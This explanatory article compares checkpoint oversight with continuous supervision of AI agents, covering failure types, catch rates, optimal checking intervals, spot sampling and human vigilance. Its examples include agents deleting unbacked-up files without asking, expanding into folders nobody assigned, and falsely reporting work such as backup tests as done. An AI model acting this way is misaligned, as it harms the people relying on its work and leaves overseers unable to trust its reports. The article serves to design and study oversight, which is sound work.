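# Occasional checkpoints and continuous supervision in the human oversight of AI agents

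## What are the two ways to oversee an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent means monitoring what the agent does and intervening when it goes wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or filling in web forms, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more generally as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task.

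People oversee AI agents in two broad ways. In checkpoint oversight, a person makes decisions only at a few chosen points: the agent's plan, a milestone, an irreversible action, or the finished result. In continuous supervision, a person attends to the work throughout, either by approving each action before the agent takes it (per-action approval) or by following along and interrupting when something looks wrong (live watching). The practical question is which method catches more failures per hour of a person's time.

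Suppose a company asks a coding agent to tidy its cloud storage. The agent deletes duplicate files, moves old logs to cheaper storage, renames folders to a common pattern, corrects access permissions, and finally writes a report. The job takes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are failures. In one failure, the agent deletes a folder of invoices that has no backup. In three, it changes the finance team's folders, which nobody asked it to touch. In five, it renames a folder with the wrong year. In the last, it writes in the report that it tested the backups, when it did not.

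An engineer who supervises this job by per-action approval answers yes or no to 1,000 permission prompts, one for each action. If she watches live instead, the commands scroll past at the agent's pace, and she can press a stop button. With checkpoints, she reads the plan, gets a prompt only when the agent is about to permanently delete something, and compares the report with the folders at the end. She does other work between these checks.

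### How often a person looks, and whether the agent waits

These arrangements differ in how often the person checks on the agent and in whether the agent stops until she answers, two differences that are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | When the person looks | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Before every action, or nearly every one | Yes, each time |
| Live watching | All the time | No |
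| Plan approval | Once, before the first action | Yes |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Whenever such an action comes up | Yes, for those actions only |
| Spot checks | At a sample of the actions | Usually not |
| Review of finished work | Once, after the last action | No, though the company can hold back the result |

Per-action approval and live watching both take a person's whole attention, so both count as continuous supervision, but they fail differently. If the engineer goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval for each action stops and waits, while an agent she was watching live keeps working unsupervised. If she stays at her desk but her mind wanders, the difference shrinks, because the invoices still go out if she clicks yes without reading. Plan approval also makes the agent wait, but she reviews its work only once, before it has done anything.

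Legal discussion of oversight draws the same two distinctions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished human approval of an AI system's output ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility of intervening ("human on the loop"). She added that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples. Gaube and colleagues build the separation into a template for designing oversight, in which the designer states whether monitoring is continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event, and then answers a similar question for intervention.

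Users tend to mix the arrangements. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found at least four forms of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning together with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. The table has no row for setting limits because that doesn't involve looking at the agent's work. A rule that bars the agent from the finance folders would prevent three of the ten failures while the engineer does something else.

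### Supervisory control and levels of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary predates AI agents. Thomas Sheridan's term "supervisory control" describes a person supervising an automated system instead of operating the process directly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, list Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor: plan the task, teach the computer the plan, monitor the automatic action, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. In continuous supervision, the supervisor spends their time monitoring and intervening, while checkpoint oversight shifts most of that time to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues favour this shift, arguing that close monitoring defeats the purpose of delegating to an agent and that attention drifts anyway.

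The habit of grading autonomy by levels also goes back to Sheridan. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that he and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment at a distance. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the role that the user has:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent carries out nothing it suggests until the user approves.
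- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

Approving each action matches the operator level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and approving irreversible actions matches the approver level. Live watching has no level of its own because the scale measures how much an agent involves its user, not how closely the user watches. A collaborator and an observer may both follow every step, but only the collaborator can correct one. Feng and colleagues also treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if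 its developers make it consult the user before each action.

### Four kinds of failure

When a person should check on an AI agent depends on the kinds of failure they might find. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for accounts of failure, found 6,623, and sorted them into 23 categories. Four broader categories are enough for deciding when to check: a single bad action, slow drift from the task, a repeated error, and a false report of success.

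A single bad action, such as the deletion of the invoices, is visible in the command just before it happens and in the damage afterwards. The closest category in the taxonomy is under-escalation, where an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking (4.2 per cent of the accounts). The engineer can put back a file that the agent moved, but she cannot restore a deleted folder that has no backup. Even if she is watching live, she may have only a second or two to stop the deletion, so the agent has to wait to give her a fair chance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation before irreversible steps. It also recommends that the agent use drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever it can, so that fewer steps are irreversible and the engineer can still repair a mistake she finds later.

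Slow drift is harder to see because each action can look reasonable on its own. Renaming one finance folder could be part of a tidy-up, and the failure becomes clear only when someone compares a series of actions with the original request. The taxonomy covers drift under unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5 per cent) and execution deviation (11.5 per cent), where the agent departs from the expected course of work. Plan approval is weak protection against drift. One user complained that after they approve a plan, the agent quietly does something else. People can usually reverse the individual steps, but the longer the drift continues, the more steps there are to reverse. Baum and colleagues consider such cumulative failures a weakness of periodic review, since the harm may be done by the time the pattern is clear. They propose that people write down limits in advance, along with conditions for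 escalating a decision to a person.

A reviewer can spot a repeated error from its first occurrence, and each repetition is another chance to catch it. A spot check of any one of the five misnamed folders reveals the problem in the others. Finding the error later means more cleaning up, although correcting one rule can often fix all the copies. The taxonomy has no category for repetition itself, but its most frequent category, unbounded or idle execution (15.4 per cent), is similar. The agent keeps running without making progress, and the time and money it spends are lost.

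A false report of success doesn't exist until the agent makes it, and someone has to compare it with the files to discover that it is false. Mittal and colleagues call this execution misrepresentation (10.3 per cent) and cite a user who later found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had. Per-action approval is poor at catching this, because the backup test that the agent never ran doesn't produce an approval prompt. The report is easy to correct, but actions people take based on it may not be, for instance if they wipe the old disks because they think the backup was tested.

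The percentages are shares of what people chose to post, largely in forums about coding, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. When the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the categories that more of them had encountered were not the ones posted most often on Reddit. Across the 23 categories, the more serious the respondents rated a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated under-escalation and execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice. Nobody measured actual detection, but if these expectations are roughly right, a simple count of caught failures will overrepresent the mild ones.

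### Catch rate, false alarms and yield

The catch rate is the share of failures shown to a reviewer that the reviewer notices and stops. It measures results, not diligence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which people did programming tasks with an agent, distinguishes how carefully participants felt they had checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they made a catch, meaning that they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted.

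A false alarm is a harmless action that a reviewer, or monitoring software, treats as a failure. The catch rate means little without it, since an engineer who refuses everything catches all ten failures and gets no tidying done. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, uses both rates to separate two qualities in the person. Sensitivity is the ability to tell bad actions from good ones. The criterion is the amount of evidence the person needs before objecting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a way to study people who oversee AI. In its simplest form the formulas are

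d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, H is the catch rate and F is the share of harmless actions that set off a false alarm. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the person is guessing. A positive c means reluctance to object, and a negative c means readiness.

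Here are two imaginary reviewers who each go through all 1,000 actions of the storage job:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 8 | 5 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 99 | 17 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 891 | 973 |
| Catch rate (H) | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate (F) | 10% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 1.06 |

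The strict reviewer catches more bad actions, but she is no better at telling them from good ones. She objects on weaker evidence, and 99 of her 107 objections are mistaken. A reviewer can even catch more while being slightly worse at telling bad actions from good ones. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, imagines a spiritualist and a sceptic who listen for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist detects 92 per cent of the voices and the sceptic 58 per cent. But the spiritualist also hears a voice in 48 per cent of the empty clips, compared with 9 per cent for the sceptic, and is slightly worse overall at telling voices from noise (a sensitivity of 1.46 against 1.54).

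A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information or more training, while one whose criterion is too high may only need permission to object. Some people who miss things have partly seen them. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among people who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64 per cent could still pick the side of a screen where an unexpected line had appeared, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Signal detection theory needs a definite item to judge, however, so it suits the deletion of a folder much better than drift.

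Yield is the number of failures caught per hour of human attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and yield measures what that attention achieves. If reading an action takes ten seconds and settling an objection takes two minutes, whether or not the objection is right, the strict reviewer spends 6.3 hours on the job and catches 1.26 failures an hour, while the lenient one spends 3.5 hours and catches 1.42 an hour. The lenient reviewer therefore has the better yield but lets three more failures through. Which reviewer a company should want depends on whether it has other work for the hours the lenient one saves. Checkpoints can raise yield further while lowering the total caught, because a person who looks at a few well-chosen actions may catch one failure within minutes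 and never see the others.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, saving the invoices may be worth more than catching all five misnamed folders, even though it counts as one failure caught and the folders count as five. Timing also matters, because an engineer who discovers at the final review that the invoices are gone has noticed the failure too late to prevent the harm.

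## How often should a person check, in theory?

The yield of any way of checking follows from a short formula:

yield = F × s × H ÷ A

F is the number of failures in the job, s is the share of them in what the person looks at, H is her catch rate, and A is her time in hours. Under per-action approval, s equals 1 because she sees every action. Checkpoints lower s, so they can be worthwhile only if they also save enough time or raise the catch rate.

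### Every action or twenty checkpoints

Suppose the engineer approves all 1,000 actions of the storage job, spending ten seconds on each, and catches 14 per cent of the failures. Alternatively, she makes 20 checks of three minutes each, which cover 40 per cent of the failures, and she catches 60 per cent of those. The 14 per cent figure comes from research on people supervising an agent step by step, and the other figures are illustrative.

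| | Per-action approval | Twenty checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Failures she sees | 10 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 14% | 60% |
| Failures she catches | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Failures that get through | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Yield | 0.5 an hour | 2.4 an hour |

The checkpoints would still catch more failures per hour than per-action approval if they were much worse placed. In one hour they catch 10 × s × 0.6 failures, where s is the share of failures they contain. This equals the 0.5 caught by per-action approval when s is about 8 per cent, or less than one of the ten failures. Above that share, the engineer catches more failures per hour, but catches more in total only if s is at least 23 per cent.

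However, a job can be unsafe even when the yield is good. In this example, 7.6 of the ten failures get past the checkpoints, and the formula does not rule out the deleted invoices being among them.

Most of the checkpoints' advantage comes from the catch rate. At ten seconds an action, the engineer can read 18 actions in a three-minute check, so 20 checks could cover 360 of the 1,000. Blocks of actions chosen at random would contain 36 per cent of the failures, nearly as many as the 40 per cent in the example. If she could keep up a 60 per cent catch rate through all 1,000 prompts, she would stop six failures, or 2.2 an hour, and the two yields would be almost the same. Checkpoints therefore have a higher yield only if they are well chosen or if catch rates fall when people check everything, as research on attention suggests they do.

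Per-action approval takes two hours of attention for each failure caught, while checkpoints take 25 minutes. Two hours is a long time to spend catching a misnamed folder, but very little to spend catching an error that affects a year's invoices. This is a reason to approve irreversible actions one by one, even if that is a poor way to handle the rest.

According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which covers AI in regulated firms, a tool is worth using even with full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it by hand, as when software copies fields out of documents. The tool isn't worth using with full review if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. If the engineer could rename a folder herself in 12 seconds, a ten-second prompt would save her only two seconds.

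Errors that spread make the calculation less simple. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which a is the share of actions that go ahead without review, and the expected cost per action is

C(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β is the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review everything when h is greater than r and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread and h is below r, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (r − h) ÷ 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. If h is 0.3r and β is 1.5, that share is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions.

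In the model, a review always prevents the harm. A reviewer with a catch rate of 14 per cent prevents only 14 per cent of it, so without spreading, reviewing everything would be worthwhile only if h were at least about seven times r.

### The best interval when mistakes can be undone

The only harm from many mistakes is that work has to be redone. The standard answer to how often to check for these mistakes comes from supercomputing, where a calculation may run for weeks on machines that crash every few hours. Programs save their state at intervals so that they can resume after a crash. (Engineers call the saved copy a checkpoint, which is different from a person's decision point.) In 1974, J. W. Young published a formula for the interval that best balances the time spent saving against the work repeated after a crash, and J. T. Daly later refined it.

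The derivation in Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, carries over easily to a person checking an agent. Let a check cost as much as c steps of the agent's work, let the agent make one error every m steps on average, and let the person check every T steps. Checking then costs c/T per step. An error falls, on average, halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo T/2 steps, and with one error every m steps this comes to T/(2m) per step. Altogether:

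overhead per step = c/T + T/(2m)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + 1/(2m), is zero, which gives

T = √(2cm)

The storage job has one failure per 100 actions, so m is 100. If a check takes as long as two steps, T is the square root of 400, or 20 steps.

| Check every | Checking, per step | Redoing, per step | Total overhead |
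|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.00 | 0.005 | 2.005 |
| 10 steps | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

At the best interval, the two sources of overhead are equal. The exact choice matters little near that point, since halving or doubling the interval adds only a quarter to the overhead, but checking every step creates ten times as much overhead as checking every 20 steps. The best interval grows with the square root of the agent's reliability, so an agent that becomes four times as reliable needs checks only half as often. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer system that fails once an hour. It should save every 1.4 minutes if saving takes one second, and every 7.7 minutes if saving takes 30 seconds.

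The formula needs several assumptions, and some of them fit agents badly.

- **Steady errors.** Errors arrive at a constant average rate. When failures are more frequent at the start, as with some computer hardware, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that the intervals should begin short and grow. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions is a similar case.
- **Rare errors.** The interval is short compared with m, so that two errors seldom fall between the same two checks. The 100-step row in the table already stretches this.
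- **A common currency.** The person's time and the agent's time count equally. If a minute of the engineer's time is worth four of the agent's, c rises from 2 to 8 and the interval from 20 steps to 40.
- **Reliable checks.** The person notices every error at the next check.
- **Partial repair.** The person can find the first bad step and keep the good work before it.
- **Recoverable errors.** Redoing the work puts everything right, which excludes the deletion of the invoices.

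Without partial repair, the agent has to go back to the last check and redo the whole interval. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) include this case in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, their study of computer errors that go unnoticed until a test reveals them. The term for redone work doubles to T/m, and the best interval falls to √(cm), or 14 steps in the example.

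In theory, a fallible reviewer should also check more often. If she notices an existing error with probability H at each check, it survives 1/H − 1 further intervals on average, and the lost work grows from T/2 to T(1/H − ½). The best interval becomes √(cm ÷ (1/H − ½)), which is 13 steps for a catch rate of 60 per cent and between 5 and 6 for a catch rate of 14 per cent. This assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the error and that checking more often doesn't lower the catch rate. If it does, following the formula could make things worse, because more frequent checks would make the reviewer miss more errors, which would shorten the recommended interval again.

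Late discovery is also a problem when a company keeps only a few old versions of its files, because by then every version may contain the error. Aupy and colleagues simulated a ten-day calculation that kept three saved copies and made a new one about every 100 minutes. The risk that an error would go unnoticed until no clean copy remained was about 1 in 2,600. When they made saving ten times faster, the best interval fell to under 35 minutes and the risk rose to 1 in 2, because three copies now covered a much shorter time. A company that relies on backups to undo an agent's mistakes therefore needs at least one copy older than the longest time a mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

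An experiment with a language model in place of the human checker shows how much the interval should depend on the task. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the model check a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and offer guidance on 300 bug-fixing tasks. On the 155 tasks that the agent had failed without help, it solved 24 per cent with a check every 3 steps and 14 per cent with a check every 15. On the 145 that it had solved alone, it solved at least 88 per cent at every interval. Because nobody knows in advance which kind of task they have, *Cadence* proposes a monitor that lengthens the interval after each check that finds nothing serious and returns to the shortest interval after one that does. A person could follow the same rule, since every clean check is some evidence that m is larger than they thought.

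### A model based on how people check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) replace the single interval with a schedule that can space checks unevenly, for tasks with a known series of steps. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take over from the agent, and one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

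Most of the participants' checking followed a pattern the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The user first checks whether the current state is right. If it is wrong, they diagnose the problem by going back to the last state they know is good and stepping forward until they reach the first error. They correct that step by telling the agent what to do instead, and the agent redoes everything from there.

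The model puts a time on each part. Let V(i) be the expected time still to come once the user has verified everything up to step i, and let E(i, j) be that time if the next check comes after step j. With the same timings for every step, the recurrence is

E(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i+1 to j all correct) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

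and V(i) is the smallest E(i, j) over all possible next checks j. In words, the user always pays for one confirmation. If all is well, they carry on from step j. If the first error was at step m, they inspect each step up to m, explain the correction, wait while the agent redoes steps m to j, and continue with only the steps before m verified. The chance that the first error is at m is the chance that every step before it since the last check succeeded, multiplied by the chance that m failed.

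Each value of V depends mainly on values for later steps, so a computer can find the best schedule by working backwards from the end. This technique, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every possible schedule separately. The time spent explaining corrections does not affect which schedule is best, because the user has to fix every error wherever the checks are.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a task of five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified four steps, only step 5 remains, so

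V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

which gives 1.53 units. With three steps verified, a check after step 4 leads to an expected 2.96 units and waiting until after step 5 leads to 2.39, so it is better to wait. Continuing back to the start, the expected totals are 7.7 units if the first check comes after step 1, 7.5 after step 2, 7.9 after step 3, 8.4 after step 4 and 8.9 after step 5. The best schedule is therefore to check after step 2 and again at the end. If the first check reveals that step 2 was wrong, the next one moves to after step 3.

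The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error in either one spoils all the work built on it. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

The schedule also varies with reliability much as it does under the square-root formula. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the user should check nearly every step if each succeeds 70 per cent of the time or less, and only once, at the end, if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. In the 99 per cent case, a confirmation takes as long as one step, so the square-root formula gives an interval of 14 steps, almost the whole task.

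The researchers then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, placed early, midway or late. Intermediate checks cut the average time to finish a task from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred them. They cut completion time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came midway, but lengthened it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late.

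This is good evidence that checking only at the end wastes time, but weaker evidence about yield. The agent's running time made up 78 per cent of the measured time, and a person could have done something else meanwhile. With intermediate checks, participants spent more time confirming and 17 per cent less time diagnosing. Diagnosis averaged only about 22 seconds per task, so the reduction saved about four seconds. Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have been time spent waiting for the agent rather than attention.

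The experiment did not compare checkpoints with continuous supervision, since no participants had to approve every step. Zhou and colleagues instead simulated a range of checking frequencies, with 5,000 tasks for each. Total time was high with very few checks and with nearly one per step, and the model's schedule matched or slightly beat the best frequency in between. But the simulated user catches every error present at a check and can always repair it by redoing steps. A real person approving every step may miss errors, and some failures cannot be repaired. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

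### Random spot checks

A company that runs an agent many times can also review complete sessions at random, where a session is one run from request to result. If reviewers sample a share q of the sessions and catch a share H of the faults in them, each session with the fault has a chance of qH of revealing it. Over n such sessions, the chance of finding the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − qH)ⁿ

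If a reviewer samples 5 per cent of sessions and catches 60 per cent of the faults in them, qH is 3 per cent, which is the chance of discovering a fault that occurs once. The chance of discovering it at least once rises to 78 per cent if it occurs in 50 sessions and 95 per cent if it occurs in 100. Sampling can therefore work well against a wrong rule in the agent's instructions but be nearly useless against a single deletion.

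Random sampling doesn't raise the number of failures a reviewer sees per hour of reading, because a random sample contains the same proportion of failures as the whole. It helps only with repeated faults, and it finds those late. If a fault occurs in every session, finding it takes 33 sessions on average, and someone has to repair or live with the results of the earlier ones.

The 78 per cent figure is also correct only if each look at the fault is an independent chance to recognise it. Suppose instead that the reviewer recognises 60 per cent of faults every time she sees them and never recognises the other 40 per cent, perhaps because she lacks the knowledge to spot them. The chance of discovery in 50 sessions then falls to 55 per cent, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 60. Sending some sessions to a second reviewer with different expertise would raise the chance more than having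 the first reviewer read extra sessions.

### How many agents one person can serve

Checking less often frees a person to look after several agents. Research on robots calls the number that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure autonomy by "neglect time", the time that a robot can go without attention. For AI agents the formula becomes

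number of agents = (running time + attention time) ÷ attention time

If each agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can oversee ten agents, a fan-out of 30 ÷ 3. While the person deals with one agent, the other nine are running.

In the storage job, suppose each action takes the agent five seconds. Per-action approval needs ten seconds of attention after every five seconds of work, so the fan-out is 1.5, and the engineer can supervise only one agent without agents having to queue for her attention. With 20 checkpoints, the agent runs for a little over four minutes between three-minute checks, and she can supervise two. To supervise ten, she would have to let each agent run for 27 minutes, or 324 actions, between checks. At one failure per 100 actions, she would find about three failures at every check. If a minute of her time and a minute of the agent's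 count equally, 324 actions is the best interval under the square-root formula only if the agent fails about once in 1,460 actions. A large fan-out therefore requires a much more reliable agent as well as less frequent checks.

The formula gives an upper limit, since it leaves no time for other work and no slack when two agents need attention at once. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues use neglect times to predict how well teams of robots perform, but only under certain assumptions of independence. In practice, requests for attention overlap. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have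 stopped, and one has to wait while the person answers the other.

The paper's mathematical model assumes that the person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can search for the answer itself, continue with other parts of its task, or ask. A question that an agent could have answered from old records may delay one that only the person can answer. An agent with plenty of other work can also do better by asking early, because the answer may arrive before it has to stop. The paper proves that no method of ranking questions one agent at a time is always best, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue. Its own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, this method reduced the total penalty, which includes delay and interruptions, by 18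 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

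## How well can people watch for rare failures?

Much of the case for checkpoints depends on people catching a smaller share of failures when they have to check everything. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes these operators as well trained and obviously motivated, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the misses.

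### The fall in detection during a watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948. He recreated the operators' job with a pointer that moved round a blank white dial in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. Each watch lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

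Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of it occurred within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. Some tasks produce it much faster. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images stay on a screen for 0.8 seconds and the observer has to spot the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection drops within three minutes. These results are averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow the average pattern closely and that some experiments find no decline, so half an hour is not a natural limit for everyone.

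Observers also detect fewer targets when the harmless events between them come quickly, even if the proportion of targets stays the same, and their detection rate usually falls more over time. They do worse when events come at irregular intervals too, because they can't rest their attention in between. An agent that issues commands every few seconds, with unpredictable pauses, creates both problems for someone watching live. Per-action approval avoids part of this difficulty because the agent waits for a decision before each action.

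### Reluctance, lost sensitivity and lapses

A falling catch rate has more than one possible cause. Suppose the strict reviewer of the storage job starts by catching 80 per cent of failures and objecting to 10 per cent of harmless actions, and an hour later catches only 60 per cent. Her false alarms help to show what has changed:

| | At the start | Later, if more reluctant | Later, if less sensitive |
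|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

Encouraging a supervisor to object might help if she has become more reluctant to do so. But if she has become worse at telling failures from normal behavior, encouragement would mostly add false alarms, and she needs a rest or a clearer display.

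Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes occurs. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a 1977 review found that observers consistently became stricter and only sometimes lost sensitivity. By contrast, a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

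Critics reply that some of these losses of sensitivity are artefacts. Observers in many experiments raise almost no false alarms from the start. If they become more reluctant to respond, they catch fewer targets but their false alarms can hardly fall any further, and the standard formulas count this as lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. Most of the other words named ordinary objects, but for one group a few named creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, people still became more reluctant over time, but their sensitivity didn't fall.

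A newer method fits a curve to how detection varies with the strength of the signal. This lets researchers estimate how often people lapse, missing even an obvious target because their attention is elsewhere. The first such study found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity. Later work has supported the first two findings more consistently than the third. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues whose title reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing, "but not sensitivity". Klein and Feltmate think it is too early to rule out lost sensitivity in every kind of watch. For someone supervising an agent, growing reluctance and lapses are better-supported risks than lost sensitivity.

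### Exhaustion, boredom or shifting effort

There are three main explanations for why performance falls. One is that watching uses up limited mental resources. Another is that watching is so monotonous that the mind wanders. The third is that people keep weighing the watch against other things they could be doing, often without noticing, and put in less effort as it comes to seem less worthwhile. The explanations imply different things about breaks and workload:

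| Explanation | Breaks | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted resources | Rest restores performance | Harder tasks cause a steeper fall |
| Boredom | A change of activity can help as much as rest | Emptier tasks cause a steeper fall |
| Shifting effort | A break helps if the watch seems worthwhile again afterwards | The fall depends on rewards and on competing tasks |

In some of the oldest evidence on breaks, Mackworth found that either a half-hour rest or a telephone call could reduce or remove the decrement. A call gives little rest, so this finding is more consistent with boredom or shifting effort than with exhaustion.

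The evidence on workload is mixed. In some experiments performance declined more steeply in harder tasks, while in others it was worse in easier ones. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell under both low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though researchers have not always repeated this result. Rewards improve performance, but only briefly. Lupiáñez and colleagues also report recent studies in which the minds of more motivated and interested participants wandered less and their performance declined less.

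Overload, boredom and shifting effort may each partly explain why attention declines. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 123 people responded to targets for about 12 minutes while doing a simulated driving task. They reasoned that overload should cause declines mainly when targets come quickly and boredom when they come slowly, while shifting effort could improve performance on one task as it worsens on the other. The declines varied with the pace and the measure, and Rann and Almor concluded that no single account explained them all. An engineer who approves routine commands from one slow agent may therefore do better with more to do, while one who watches six agents may need less.

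### The effect of rarity

People also miss more failures when failures are rare, even if they have just begun work and can take as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking ordinary volunteers to look for tools in cluttered, overlapping images resembling X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that each image stayed on screen until the volunteer chose to move on, so volunteers did not have to catch something brief. They missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with a tool from 50 per cent to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate.

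In a related experiment, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20 per cent of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40 per cent when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* also describes a test of whether radiologists at a Boston hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 100 extra cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal screening work. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. A group of radiologists who read the same cases in one session, where half had cancer, missed 12 per cent.

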